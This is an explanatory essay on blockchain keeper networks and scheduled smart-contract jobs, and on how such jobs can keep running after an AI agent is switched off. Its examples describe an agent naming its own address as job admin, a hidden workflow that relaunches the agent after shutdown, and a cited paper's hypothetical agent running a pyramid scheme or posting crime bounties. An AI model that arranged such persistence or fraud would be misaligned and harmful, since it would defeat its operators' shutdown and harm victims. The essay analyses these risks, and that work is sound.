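# Keeper Networks, Scheduled Smart-Contract Transactions and the Shutdown of AI Agents

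## Why a smart contract needs someone to start it

A keeper network is a service that starts programs stored on a blockchain, either at set times or when some condition comes true. Developers use these networks for tasks such as recurring payments, and the best known are Chainlink Automation and Gelato. An AI agent that controls a blockchain address can also register such tasks, and they may keep running after the operator switches the agent off. How much that matters depends on how blockchains start programs, and in particular on the fact that a program on most blockchains cannot start itself.

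### Blockchains, addresses and keys

A blockchain is a record of transactions, with copies kept on many computers instead of in one central database. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that transactions are grouped into blocks, each cryptographically linked to the one before it, so that tampering with an old entry can be detected. Under normal operation, nobody can change a transaction after the network has published it. Some blockchains admit only approved participants, but Ethereum, which made smart contracts popular, lets anyone read the record and add to it.

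Participants in Ethereum act through addresses, which are strings of 42 characters. An ordinary address is calculated from a private key, a secret number that software usually picks at random, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* compares the key to a password and the address to an account number that its owner can share. Unlike a bank password, though, a private key can't be reset, because Ethereum has no office that issues replacements. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, anyone with the private key controls the account. Two people with copies of the same key have equal power over it.

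A transaction is an instruction signed with a private key. It can transfer ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) or make the network run a program. The signature lets every computer on the network check that someone with the right key authorised the transaction. The sender broadcasts the transaction, which waits in a pool with others until a validator, one of the participants who assemble and check blocks, includes it in a block.

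The sender also pays a fee for the computation a transaction uses. Ethereum measures this computation in units of gas and charges a price for each unit. A plain transfer takes 21,000 units. In the worked example in *Gas and fees*, each unit costs 12 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), made up of a compulsory base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei to the validator, so the transfer costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. Running a program takes more steps and costs more. The sender owes the fee even if the transaction fails, and if the sender offers too little, the transaction may run late or never.

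### Code that cannot wake itself

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. It has its own address and can hold money. *Introduction to smart contracts*, in Ethereum's documentation, borrows the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, which dispenses a snack without a shop assistant once someone puts in the money and chooses one. By default nobody can delete a contract, and nobody can reverse a payment it has made.

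A vending machine also stands idle until somebody puts in a coin, and so does a contract. A contract's address has no private key behind it, so a contract cannot sign a transaction, and without a signature there is no transaction. Contracts can call other contracts and even create new ones, but only in the course of a transaction that is already under way. A chain of ten contracts calling one another still has a person or an ordinary computer program at its beginning. The rule takes up one line in Solidity's *Contracts*, part of the manual for the main language in which programmers write Ethereum contracts: "There is no “cron” concept in Ethereum". (Cron is the standard scheduling tool on many ordinary computers.)

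A tenant might want a contract to pay her rent on the first of each month. She puts a year's rent into it and writes a function that checks the date, checks that this month's rent is still owed, and pays the landlord. On the first of the month, nothing happens unless somebody calls the function. It can use the current block's timestamp to reject a call on the 28th, but it cannot call itself on the 1st. If nobody calls it until the 4th, the landlord is paid three days late.

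She also can't get round this by calling the function early and having it loop until the date arrives. Code inside a transaction can read only the timestamp of its own block, which stays the same however long the loop runs, and every turn of the loop uses gas. When the gas runs out, the network undoes the code's changes, but the tenant still pays for the computation.

*Time in Blockchain-Based Process Execution* (Ladleif and Weske, 2020) describes the same limitation in business software. Its running example is a mobile phone operator that sends an invoice on the 1st of each month and a reminder, with a fine, every seven days. When the operator submits a fine, a contract can check whether seven days have passed, but it cannot keep a timer and add the fine by itself. Even the check is approximate, because a block's timestamp differs from the time the sender signed the transaction by however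 long the transaction waited.

A few blockchains can call a contract themselves at a scheduled time, whereas on Ethereum the call has to come from outside. Thorn's *Real-world applications of protocol-level smart contract automation on Hedera* (2026) describes a change to the Hedera network that lets contracts schedule their own future runs. The Flow blockchain offers something similar, and its *Scheduled Transactions* lists recurring payments among the uses. According to Flow, a repeating schedule continues until somebody stops it.

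### Keepers

For the rent, the outside caller could be the tenant, or the landlord, who has more reason to remember. It could also be a keeper, a person or program that sends the transaction to start a contract call when it is due, usually for a fee. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a survey of lending, trading and other finance run by smart contracts, explains why whole financial systems depend on keepers. A lending contract may need to sell a borrower's collateral when its price drops too far. The contract cannot start the sale itself, so it offers the collateral at a discount to whoever does.

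Ritual's *Scheduled Transactions*, the documentation of a blockchain with built-in scheduling, mentions three kinds of keeper: developers who run their own bots, services such as Gelato and Chainlink Automation, and traders who look for contracts that pay a reward for the call. The older Ethereum Alarm Clock let any address start a scheduled call once it was due. The user who scheduled the call paid about 102% of the gas cost, with the extra 2% split between the person who started it and the creator of the service. The service did not guarantee that anyone would start the call. A job that any address may start is an open job.

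A keeper network is an organised group of keepers that runs jobs registered with it. A scheduled job is a contract call registered to run at set times or on a condition. Its trigger is the time or condition that makes it due. The tenant's problem is a standard case, and Gelato's *Trigger Types* includes "on the 1st of every month" among its sample schedules.

Keepers have limited power. A keeper signs with its own key and pays the gas up front, but *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) points out that it can only attempt the transaction and does not control whether the transaction gets into a block, or ahead of which others. A keeper also cannot rewrite the contract it calls. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), which analyses contracts that hold assets under fixed conditions, treats a malicious keeper as a threat to the timing of a payment but not to the assets.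 A bad keeper could delay the landlord's rent but could not send it to someone else, because the contract's code fixes the recipient and the amount.

### Agents with wallets, and two meanings of shutdown

An AI agent with a wallet is an AI model run in a loop by ordinary software. In each cycle, the software gives the model a goal and the latest results, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. The wallet is a tool the model can call to sign a transaction with a private key.

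How much such an agent can leave behind depends on what its operator lets it do. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, sorts the ways of connecting agents to blockchains into five patterns, from systems that only read data to systems that sign for themselves. An agent that only reads cannot schedule anything. An agent that drafts transactions for a person to approve can schedule a job if the person approves it, perhaps without understanding what the job will do. An agent that signs for itself can schedule jobs without anyone's approval. Algithami calls the private key a "bearer asset", meaning that whoever holds it has control, as with a banknote. The network's signature check does not show whether the signer was the agent, its owner or a thief.

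Shutting down an agent of this sort can mean two different things. It can mean that the agent stops computing because the operator ends the process, so the model makes no new decisions and signs nothing new. It can also mean that the effects the agent arranged, such as payments and trades, stop too. The difference hardly arises with a chatbot that only produces text. An agent with a wallet is more like an employee who sets up a standing order at the firm's bank and then leaves. The money still goes out every month until someone with authority over the account tells the bank to stop. A leftover job is a scheduled job that can still run after the agent that created it has stopped.

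### The weekly payment

Suppose a company runs an agent that manages its suppliers. The agent writes a contract and puts 2.6 ETH into it, enough for 52 payments of 0.05 ETH to a freelance designer. Its one function, *pay*, sends a payment and fails if the last one was less than six days ago, so an extra call in the same week moves nothing. The limit is six days rather than seven because one week's transaction may wait a little longer than the next, leaving slightly less than seven days between them. The agent then registers a job with a keeper network to call *pay* every Monday at 09:00, and deposits money with the network to cover gas and the keepers' fees. From then on, the network monitors the job and executes the function, as Chainlink describes its own version of the process.

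The company switches the agent off on the Wednesday after the third payment. The job comes due the following Monday at 09:00, and a keeper signs a transaction with its own key. The contract checks that more than six days have passed since the last payment and sends the designer 0.05 ETH. The contract held 2.45 ETH when the agent stopped, so it can make 49 payments without anyone at the company doing anything.

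The example has five separate parts, and switching off the agent directly affects one of them.

| Part | What it is here | Effect of switching off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model and its loop, on the company's server | Stops |
| Job | The entry in the keeper network's records: call *pay* every Monday at 09:00 | None |
| Target contract | The program with the *pay* function | None |
| Money | 2.45 ETH in the contract, plus the deposit for gas and keepers' fees | None |
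| Keys | The private key to the agent's address | None, unless the only copy was on a machine that the company wipes |

Destroying the agent's key stops the agent from signing new transactions, but the Monday payments continue because they never use that key. The agent signed when it created the contract and when it registered the job, and since then the keepers have signed. Destroying the key may make matters worse. If the keeper network recorded the agent's address as the job admin (the address entitled to cancel it), the company has lost its means of cancelling the job.

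If the agent had signed and sent each Monday's payment itself, switching it off on the Wednesday would have ended the payments, because nobody else would have sent them. The two arrangements look the same to the designer until the agent stops.

### Fixed calls and calls that start another program

Each weekly payment calls the same function with the same recipient and amount, so anyone who reads the contract can work out in advance that the most it will ever do is pay a designer 2.6 ETH over a year. A more complicated contract might adjust the amount to a market price, but its code would still set the limits.

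Other scheduled calls start something whose limits are not in the contract. A running contract can write an entry, called an event, in a public log, and programs on ordinary computers can watch for it. Chainlink's *Event-Driven Smart Contract Execution Explained* describes machines that listen for particular events on one blockchain and then trigger actions on another. The same mechanism could start an AI agent. Suppose the Monday job, instead of paying the designer, wrote an event, and a rented server responded by launching a fresh copy of the company's agent with its own key. After switching off one process on Wednesday, the company would unknowingly have another running on Monday. Ritual's *Scheduled Transactions* describes scheduled calls that can themselves include heavier computing, and the brokers who arrange that work get one block's notice.

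A job that launches an agent can do far more than a fixed call, because the new agent makes fresh decisions and may schedule further jobs. It also has many more requirements. Someone has to run and pay for a server, the model has to be available, and the new copy needs its own key and money. In an ordinary set-up, a company controls each of these and can turn it off, so such a job is often easier to break than the weekly payment, which needs only a keeper, some gas and the blockchain.

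The two are also hard to tell apart by looking at the contract. Suppose *pay* writes an event each time it runs, as payment functions commonly do. If someone later sets up a server that launches an agent whenever that event appears, the Monday call will also start the agent, even though neither the job nor the contract has changed.

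## How keeper networks run a scheduled job

The Monday payment needs a keeper to sign a transaction every week at 09:00. The payment contract pays the designer no matter which keeper signs, so who sends the transaction, and when, is decided outside that contract. In a keeper network, the keepers must learn that the job exists and agree that it is due, one of them must send the transaction, and the network must repay that keeper. Chainlink Automation is the easiest network to follow through these steps, because Chainlink publishes its contract code as well as its documentation. Chainlink has announced closing dates in mid-2026 for versions 1.x and 2.1 of the service, but the replacement keeps much of the design.

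### Registering the job

Chainlink calls a scheduled job an upkeep. To create one, somebody sends a request to a contract called the registrar, along with a deposit, usually in LINK, Chainlink's own token. Chainlink's *AutomationRegistrar2_3*, the registrar's source code, lists the fields of a request. For the Monday payment, the agent might fill in the main ones like this:

```
target contract:  the company's payment contract
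admin address:    the agent's address
gas limit:        100,000 units
trigger type:     condition
check data:       empty
deposit:          5 LINK
```

The registrar rejects a request if the deposit is below a minimum, the admin address is blank, or the registry does not accept the token. It does not compare the admin address with the sender's, so the agent could name its own address, its operator's, or an unrelated party's. The job admin is the one who can cancel the job and withdraw the remaining deposit, so the agent's choice of admin at registration determines much of what the company can do later.

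The registrar's owner decides whether a person reviews requests. For each type of trigger, the owner can approve every request automatically up to a maximum number, approve only requests from listed addresses, or approve each one by hand. With automatic approval, the job is created in the same transaction as the request. Customers can fill in a form in Chainlink's web app, but the registrar is an ordinary contract, so a program with a key and some LINK can also call it directly.

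Once a request is approved, the registrar passes it to the registry, which creates the entry that keepers work from. In version 2.1, whose code is in Chainlink's *KeeperRegistryBase2_1*, the entry holds the job's balance, its gas limit, the amount spent so far and the block in which it last ran. The registry also stores the admin address and the trigger settings. The request form has no field for an end date, so unless the target contract has its own limit, the job stays eligible until somebody cancels or pauses it or its balance runs too low.

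### Deciding that the job is due

Chainlink's *Automation Concepts* lists time schedules, event logs and custom logic as the three types of trigger. For a schedule, the customer gives the address of the target contract, the function to call, any fixed inputs and a cron expression, which has five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. Every Monday at 09:00 is "0 9 * * 1". All times are in UTC, so a payment scheduled for 09:00 goes out at 10:00 London time in summer. Chainlink's *Create a Time-Based Upkeep* notes that there is no year field, so a customer can schedule a job for every Monday in March but cannot write "every Monday until next March" in the schedule itself.

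The registry's code has only two kinds of trigger, condition and log. Chainlink provides time-based triggers by placing a small contract between the registry and the customer's contract. This contract stores the schedule, and the nodes query it to check whether the job is due. When it is, the contract calls the customer's function. A time-based job can therefore start almost any existing function, including the company's *pay*, whereas the other types need a contract written to Chainlink's format.

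With a log trigger, the job comes due when a chosen contract writes a matching event. The nodes run a function called *checkLog* to decide whether the event calls for action. The data in the event can serve as an input. A company might use this to pay a supplier as soon as a delivery contract records that the goods have arrived.

Custom logic covers everything else. The developer writes two functions, whose form appears in Chainlink's *Automation Interfaces*. *checkUpkeep* tests whether there is anything to do, and *performUpkeep* does it. A version of the Monday payment with custom logic would look roughly like this:

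```
function checkUpkeep(checkData):
    due = (it is Monday, 09:00 UTC or later)
          and (now - lastPaid > 6 days)
    return due, performData = empty

function performUpkeep(performData):
    require now - lastPaid > 6 days
    lastPaid = now
    send 0.05 ETH to the designer
```

The nodes run *checkUpkeep* at every block, but only as a simulation on their own copies of the blockchain. The simulation uses no gas and changes nothing, so a weekly job costs nothing to check between runs, and developers can do heavy work in *checkUpkeep* for free. For example, if a contract has to keep several hundred accounts topped up, *checkUpkeep* can go through them all and return the addresses of the four that have fallen below the limit as *performData*, so that the transaction only has to deal with those four. The customer sets another input, *checkData*, at registration. It allows several jobs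 to share one contract, with one job handling accounts 0 to 49, for instance, and another handling 50 to 99.

*performUpkeep* repeats the six-day test because Chainlink advises developers to check the conditions again at the start of the function. Chainlink also advises them to make sure that a successful run changes the result of *checkUpkeep* from true to false. If the developer forgot the line that updates *lastPaid*, both tests would still pass at the next block, and the nodes would run the job again, as the network is designed to do whenever the check returns true. The contract held 2.45 ETH when the company switched the agent off, so the designer could receive all 49 remaining payments in one morning.

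### Agreement among the nodes

A Chainlink node is a computer run by an approved operator, and the nodes watching the registry form their own network. According to Chainlink's *Automation Architecture*, each node simulates the checks separately. The nodes then use the OCR3 protocol to agree on which jobs to run, and sign a report that lists them. One node sends the report to the registry in a single transaction. A report can cover many customers' jobs, which share the fixed costs of that transaction.

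The registry takes a report through a function called *transmit*. Its main steps, simplified from Chainlink's *AutomationRegistry2_3*, are:

```
function transmit(report, signatures):
    require the registry is not paused
    require the sender is an approved node
    require exactly f + 1 valid signatures from approved nodes
    for each job in the report:
        if the job fails the early checks, skip it
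        otherwise call the target through the job's forwarder
    for each job that was not skipped:
        charge the job's balance
```

The network is built to tolerate up to *f* faulty nodes. Within that limit, any group of *f* + 1 signers includes at least one that works properly, so faulty nodes can't push through a report on their own. The registry also requires more than 3*f* nodes. With *f* = 1, there must be at least four nodes, and a report needs two signatures. If one of the four goes offline, the other three can still produce a valid report. The version 2.1 code allows up to 31 nodes, which lets *f* be as high as 10 and would then require 11 signatures.

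The registry checks who signed the report but does not run *checkUpkeep* itself, so it relies on the signers' claim that the job is due. If *f* + 1 nodes signed a false report on a Thursday, the registry would pass the call on to the target contract. In the example above, *performUpkeep* would reject the call because Thursday is only three days after the last payment, but a contract without such a test would pay.

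The sending node picks a gas price based on recent blocks. If the transaction is not confirmed within a few blocks, the node replaces it with one that has a higher gas price, and repeats this until the transaction is confirmed.

### The call and the bill

Each job has its own forwarder, a small contract that passes the registry's call on to the target contract. The forwarder's address stays the same even if Chainlink later moves the job to a newer registry. Because a contract can see which address is calling it, a developer can write *performUpkeep* to reject every caller except the forwarder.

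The developer has to add this restriction. Chainlink's *Secure Upkeeps Using the Forwarder* explains that anybody can call a *performUpkeep* function that does not check its caller. The company's *pay* function has no such check. The keeper network usually calls it, but the designer, who wants the money, could send the transaction himself on any Monday when the keepers fail to. A function that anybody can call is close to an open job, except that it offers no fee.

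Chainlink's scheduling contract had the same gap for years. For time-based jobs that customers set up before 11 December 2025, third parties could trigger the extra contract that holds the schedule. Chainlink warned that a caller who supplied too little gas could advance the timer to its next date without the customer's function running. In the Monday example, a stranger could have caused the designer to receive nothing that week. Chainlink recommended replacing the older jobs, which customers had to do themselves.

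After the call comes the charge. The registry charges the job even if the target function fails, much as Ethereum charges the sender of a failed transaction. The formula for version 2.3 in Chainlink's *Automation Billing and Costs* is

fee = gas price × [job's gas × (1 + premium) + overhead gas]

and the registry converts the result into LINK if the customer pays in LINK. The overhead is the gas that goes on the registry's own work. The premium pays the nodes for monitoring, and varies by blockchain. Chainlink's example is a transaction on Polygon, a cheaper network than Ethereum, where the premium was 70%. The job used 110,051 units of gas with an overhead of 80,000, at about 183 gwei per unit, and one LINK was worth about 7.31 of Polygon's own coins. Those numbers give a fee of about 0.0067 LINK. The page itself arrives at 0.008077 LINK, because its calculation applies the premium to the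 overhead as well. The code for version 2.1 leaves the overhead out of the premium, as the formula does, so the lower figure is probably the right one.

At that price, running a job every Monday for a year would cost about 0.35 LINK, and the 5 LINK deposit would last far longer than the payment contract's own money. Gas on Ethereum itself can cost much more. The charge reimburses the sending node for gas, while the premium goes into a pool that the nodes share, so they have no reason to race one another. The nodes stop running a job when its balance falls below a minimum, which Chainlink sets high enough to cover a jump in gas prices.

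### Gelato's tasks

Gelato's Web3 Functions, which were due to close on 31 March 2026, did the same work but divided it differently. A customer created a task by choosing a trigger (a time, an event or every block) and what to run. Gelato's *Overview* lists three options for what to run: a plain transaction with fixed inputs, a Solidity function that checks conditions on the blockchain, or a TypeScript function that runs on Gelato's machines and can fetch data from the internet.

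The Solidity option grew out of what Gelato's older documentation calls a resolver. It is a contract function that Gelato's machines run off-chain, like *checkUpkeep*, and it returns two values. For the Monday payment it might be:

```
function checker():
    canExec = (it is Monday, 09:00 UTC or later)
              and (now - lastPaid > 6 days)
    execPayload = instruction to call pay()
    return canExec, execPayload
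```

Gelato's *Tutorial* describes *canExec* as the signal to go ahead and *execPayload* as the call to make, including the function's name and inputs. Because the resolver specifies the function, it can sit in a separate contract, and the company would not have to add anything to its payment contract. An agent could also write a resolver for someone else's contract, as long as the function it wants to start is open to outside callers.

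Customers created tasks in a Gelato contract called Automate, and Gelato executed them through the same contract. The calls came from a proxy contract, which Gelato calls a dedicated msg.sender and set up automatically when a customer created a first task. All of a customer's tasks on one blockchain shared this sender, whereas a Chainlink forwarder belongs to a single job. If the company told its payment contract to accept calls from the agent's Gelato sender, every task the agent created afterwards could call *pay*, including tasks that the company did not know about.

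Each Chainlink job has its own balance in the registry. Gelato's customers instead funded a single account with USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and Gelato's *Subscription Plans* describes it as covering the costs of all their functions on all networks. Gelato charged the gas cost plus a percentage, which was higher on cheap networks, and a fee for computing on its machines. It also let a function pay for its own transaction out of the money it handled, although heavy computing still needed the prepaid account. A task funded this way could have continued for as long as its contract had money and Gelato kept running it.

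It is less clear how many machines handled each Gelato run. In a guide for Gelato's customers, whom it was trying to win over, Chainlink describes Gelato as a "single executor" whose result no other machine checks. Gelato describes itself on its own pages as a decentralised network of nodes. Either way, the task runs on computers that its creator does not control, so the difference has little effect on whether the task continues after its creator has stopped.

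### Chainlink's replacement and KeeperHub

The Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE) replaces the upkeep with a workflow, a program that a developer writes in TypeScript or Go and compiles to WebAssembly, a compact format that runs the same way on different machines. A handler in the program links a trigger to the code that should run. The trigger can be a cron schedule, an event log or, unlike in Automation, a request from an outside server. A schedule can run at most once every 30 seconds, but this limit does not apply to event logs. A schedule can also follow a local time zone, which would keep the London company's payment at 09:00 all year.

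A group of nodes runs the workflow, each node separately. If the workflow looks up a price on a website, every node fetches the price for itself and the group settles on one answer. To act on a blockchain, the workflow produces a report, which the nodes sign. The rest goes as follows:

```
every Monday at 09:00:
    each node runs the handler
    the nodes agree on the result and sign a report
    one transaction delivers the report to KeystoneForwarder
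    KeystoneForwarder checks the signatures
    KeystoneForwarder calls receiver.onReport(metadata, report)
    the receiver calls pay()
```

Chainlink has deployed a contract called KeystoneForwarder on each supported blockchain, and the customer supplies the receiver contract. Chainlink offers a ready-made receiver that passes calls on to a customer's old Automation contract, so the company could move its Monday job without rewriting *pay*.

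In the old system each job had its own forwarder, so a contract could identify the job from the forwarder's address. KeystoneForwarder serves many workflows, so a contract can tell from its address only that some workflow's nodes signed the report. Chainlink therefore tells customers to make the receiver check which workflow sent a report, or who that workflow's author was, and to list the functions the receiver may call. These settings matter if an agent created the receiver. A receiver that accepts only one workflow stops working permanently when somebody deletes that workflow, unless the receiver's owner changes the setting. A receiver that accepts any workflow by a given author would also accept a new workflow that the agent had deployed under the same name.

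CRE can also move part of the job out of public view. In Automation, the test for whether a custom job is due sits in a contract, where anyone can read or run it. In CRE, the developer can put the test in the compiled workflow, so that only a receiver and a series of reports are on the blockchain. A workflow can also send requests over the internet, so it could contact a server that launches an AI agent. In the earlier example of a Monday job that restarts the company's agent, a separate program had to watch for an event. A workflow could restart the agent without that program, and the company would have to look at the workflow's code to notice.

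KeeperHub, a company that sells a replacement for Gelato's service, runs more of the job on its own machines. Customers build workflows in a visual editor or describe them in plain language to an AI assistant, and the service runs them on a schedule or when an event occurs. According to KeeperHub's *Migrate from Gelato Functions*, the transactions come from a wallet that the customer controls, with its key split among several parties. This is closer to an agent using its own wallet than to Chainlink's arrangement, where the nodes sign with their own keys. AI agents can also connect to KeeperHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI models access to outside tools, and carry out transactions without running any blockchain software of their own.

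### Open jobs

In all these services a company picks the keepers. An open job leaves the choice to the market. The contract offers a fee, and whoever makes the call when it is due collects it:

```
function run():
    require now >= dueTime
    dueTime = dueTime + 7 days
    send 0.05 ETH to the designer
    send the fee to whoever called this function
```

The Ethereum Alarm Clock worked in this way, and its margin of only 2% over the gas cost explains why nobody guaranteed a run. Suppose the Monday call used 60,000 units of gas at 12 gwei each, or 0.00072 ETH. If the caller and the service's creator split the 2% evenly, the caller earned 0.0000072 ETH. When two keepers sent the transaction at once, only one could win, and the loser still owed gas for the failed attempt. Even the minimum of 21,000 units cost 0.000252 ETH, which would take 35 successful runs to earn back, so a keeper had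 little reason to take part unless it expected to be the only one.

Later versions of the Alarm Clock dealt with the race by letting a keeper reserve a job in advance. The keeper put down a deposit, and only that keeper could start the call during the first few blocks of the job's time slot. After that, anyone could start it, and a keeper that had missed its turn lost the deposit. The person scheduling the call set the reward, so they could offer more for a more urgent job.

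Keep3r, which the developer Andre Cronje launched in 2020, is a marketplace for such jobs. It is more restricted than an open job but less so than a closed network, since anyone can become a keeper by registering with the Keep3r contract and waiting a few days. The job's contract checks with Keep3r that the caller is a registered keeper, does its work, and then reports the work to Keep3r, which credits the keeper. The job's owner supplies the money, either by paying it in or by providing funds to a trading pool for KP3R, the marketplace's token. An owner who worries about careless keepers can admit only those who have put up a certain amount of KP3R or have a record of earlier work.

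Keep3r differs from Chainlink Automation mainly in who decides to run the job. Each keeper decides for itself, without a group of nodes agreeing that the job is due, and sends the transaction if it expects the call to succeed and the fee to cover the gas. A job that pays well attracts keepers who have never dealt with its owner, and they may keep running it long after the owner has forgotten about it. If the fee falls below the cost of gas, no keeper has a financial reason to call, although somebody who benefits from the result, such as the designer, might still call.

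### Blockchains that schedule calls themselves

Flow and Hedera run scheduled jobs without outside keepers. A contract or user tells the blockchain to make a call at a given time, and the computers that produce the blocks keep the request in a queue. When the time comes, they run the call as part of their ordinary work. Nobody has to sign a new transaction, because the original request included the authorisation.

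On Flow, the person scheduling a call names the code to run, the time, a computation limit and a priority, and pays the fee upfront. A high-priority call gets a reserved place near its chosen time, while a low-priority call waits until the network has room. On Hedera, a contract can schedule a call itself by giving the network the address to call, the second at which to call it, a gas limit and the inputs. The network charges for the run when it takes place. Hedera accepts calls up to about two months ahead and limits the work scheduled for any one second, so a contract may have to look for a less crowded time.

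Neither limit prevents a job from repeating for years, because a call can schedule the next one:

```
function pay():
    require now - lastPaid > 6 days
    lastPaid = now
    send 0.05 ETH to the designer
    schedule pay() for next Monday at 09:00
```

The agent has to start this loop only once, because each Monday's run books the next Monday's, and the payments don't depend on a keeper network staying open. But if a run fails, the blockchain undoes everything the run did, including the booking for the next week. A single failure, for example because the contract has only 0.04 ETH left, would therefore end the loop unless the developer had put the booking in a separate call that succeeds even when the payment fails. With a keeper network, the schedule sits outside the contract, so next Monday's attempt goes ahead whatever happened this week.

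The same Monday payment therefore depends on different people, money and records in each system:

| System | Who runs the job | Who pays | Where the job is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink Automation | A node that Chainlink has approved, with signatures from *f* + 1 nodes | The job's own prepaid balance | The registry contract on the blockchain |
| Gelato Web3 Functions | Gelato's machines, through the customer's dedicated sender | The customer's single balance for all tasks, or the function itself | The Automate contract on the blockchain; TypeScript code on a file-sharing network |
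| Chainlink Runtime Environment | A group of Chainlink nodes, through KeystoneForwarder | The customer, at prices that Chainlink gave only on request in February 2026 | Chainlink's workflow registry, with a receiver contract on the target blockchain |
| KeeperHub | KeeperHub's machines, with the customer's wallet | The customer | The customer's KeeperHub account |
| Ethereum Alarm Clock | Any address, with first turn for a keeper that reserved the job in later versions | The person who scheduled the call | A contract on the blockchain |
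| Keep3r | Any registered keeper that meets the job's conditions | The job's owner, through credit held with Keep3r | The Keep3r contract and the job's own contract |
| Flow | The computers that run the blockchain | The person who scheduled the call, in advance | The blockchain's own schedule |
| Hedera | The computers that run the blockchain | The paying account, often the contract itself, at the time of the run | The blockchain's own schedule |

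## The view that on-chain jobs can outlast an AI shutdown

None of the systems that could run the Monday payment checks whether the agent that arranged it is still switched on. Some researchers see this independence as a reason to worry about giving AI agents any access to blockchains. They have mostly written about smart contracts in general, so applying their argument to a scheduled job takes a few more steps, some better supported than others.

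### Four properties and three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels (2025) give the most developed version of this view in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper they have since revised. In their running example, a person tells an agent with a crypto wallet to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The person never asked for fraud, but the instruction didn't rule it out, and a pyramid scheme brings in money.

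Marino and Juels trace the danger to four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that owners can spend their money without going through an institution. A bank can refuse a transfer or freeze an account, and governments rely on banks to do so, but on a blockchain generally nobody can. Immutability means that nobody can undo a transaction or rewrite a contract's code afterwards. One of their examples is an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Pseudonymity means that the public record shows addresses instead of names. Trustless transactions are deals in which the contract holds the money and releases it once the seller has delivered, so a seller can safely do business with an anonymous buyer.

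Marino and Juels accept that on-chain activity can sometimes be blocked or reversed. A company that keeps customers' keys can refuse to sign, and an exchange can refuse to turn crypto into ordinary money. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens that track a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Some developers write an emergency exit into their contracts, and Ethereum has rolled back its record at least once. Marino and Juels concede that such interventions make the harms milder, and several of the defences they propose depend on them.

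The paper's three kinds of harm are autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy, the difficulty of stopping or reversing what an agent does, is the closest the paper comes to discussing leftover jobs. The agent in the example can keep collecting money from the scheme while it is active, and the contract may go on attracting victims after that because nobody can remove it. Marino and Juels call this a "long tail" of harm. Anonymity is the difficulty of connecting a harmful contract with the agent behind it. An investigator who can't tell which agent launched the scheme doesn't know which one to switch off, and may not realise that an AI was involved.

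Marino and Juels use "automaticity" to mean automatic payment, not scheduled execution. Because the contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, an agent can attract suppliers and accomplices who would never trust an anonymous stranger, and some of them may not know that they are working for a machine. In their example, the agent publishes a contract that offers a reward for a crime, and people may still try to claim the reward long after the operator has shut the agent down. The contract does nothing until someone tries to claim the reward. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe contracts that automate an agent's tasks "when invoked", a phrase that doesn't specify who invokes them.

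The pyramid scheme's contract needs no keeper because each victim sends a transaction to put money in, and the harm ends when people stop falling for it. The Monday payment has no such limit, because a keeper calls *pay* every week whether or not anyone outside the company has heard of the contract.

### The argument applied to scheduled jobs

Marino and Juels do not discuss keepers. With the facts about keeper networks added, the argument would look something like this:

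```
    the agent can register a job without anyone's approval
and the job runs without the agent
and the money for it lasts
and nobody who knows about the job is able to cancel it
and the runs do harm

so  switching off the agent does not end the harm,
    and nobody else ends it either
```

An agent can register a job without anyone's approval if it signs its own transactions and the keeper network accepts requests automatically. Marino and Juels add that an agent might learn to use blockchains without being given the tools, in which case its operator might not have thought to set limits.

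The best-supported step in the argument is that the job runs without the agent. Keepers sign with their own keys, and on Flow and Hedera the blockchain makes the call itself. There are exceptions, such as a job that needs an answer from the agent's own server each time it runs, and so fails as soon as the company turns that server off.

The payment contract still had enough money for 49 more weeks. Automaticity does matter here, because in an open job the contract guarantees the keeper's fee, so keepers have no reason to ask who set the job up or whether that party still exists. They resemble the suppliers Marino and Juels describe, who sell computing power through a contract without knowing that the buyer is an AI.

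The next step in the argument is that nobody who knows about the job can cancel it. This can be true in two ways. The company may know about the job but lack the means to cancel it, for instance because the agent named its own address as job admin and somebody has since wiped the only copy of the key. Because of sovereignty and immutability, the company then has no bank to ring and no way to edit the contract. Or the company may hold the right key but not know that there is anything to cancel. Pseudonymity contributes to this less than it might seem, since a company that set up its agent's wallet knows the address and can look up what it did. It is a much bigger obstacle for an outside victim, or for a company whose agent has created further addresses.

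A fixed call can move only the money that its contract controls, which limits the harm it can do. If the agent had entered the designer's address wrongly, the remaining 49 payments would go to a stranger, and the company could lose at most 2.45 ETH. A job that trades a fund every morning on a rule that no longer makes sense could lose the whole fund. Outsiders could be harmed only if the setup goes further, for example if the contract takes in other people's money or the job launches a new agent.

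The argument supports a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one is that switching off the agent is not enough to stop the job, provided that the agent can register the job, the job runs without the agent, and the money lasts. The weekly payment already shows this, and it remains true even if the company could cancel the job in one transaction. The stronger conclusion, that the harm continues and nobody ends it, requires every step of the argument and fails if one informed person at the company has the admin key.

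Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these harms are not new to blockchains, since people were launching fraudulent contracts and forgetting honest ones long before AI agents had wallets. They answer that agents can act in large numbers, tend to make mistakes or misread their goals, and may acquire money as a step towards some other goal. For scheduled jobs, the point about large numbers seems to me the most persuasive.

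A person who sets up three standing jobs will probably remember them, but a company whose 500 agents have each registered three jobs has 1,500 to account for. It may turn off all the agents with a single command.

### Unstoppable agents in the IC3 survey

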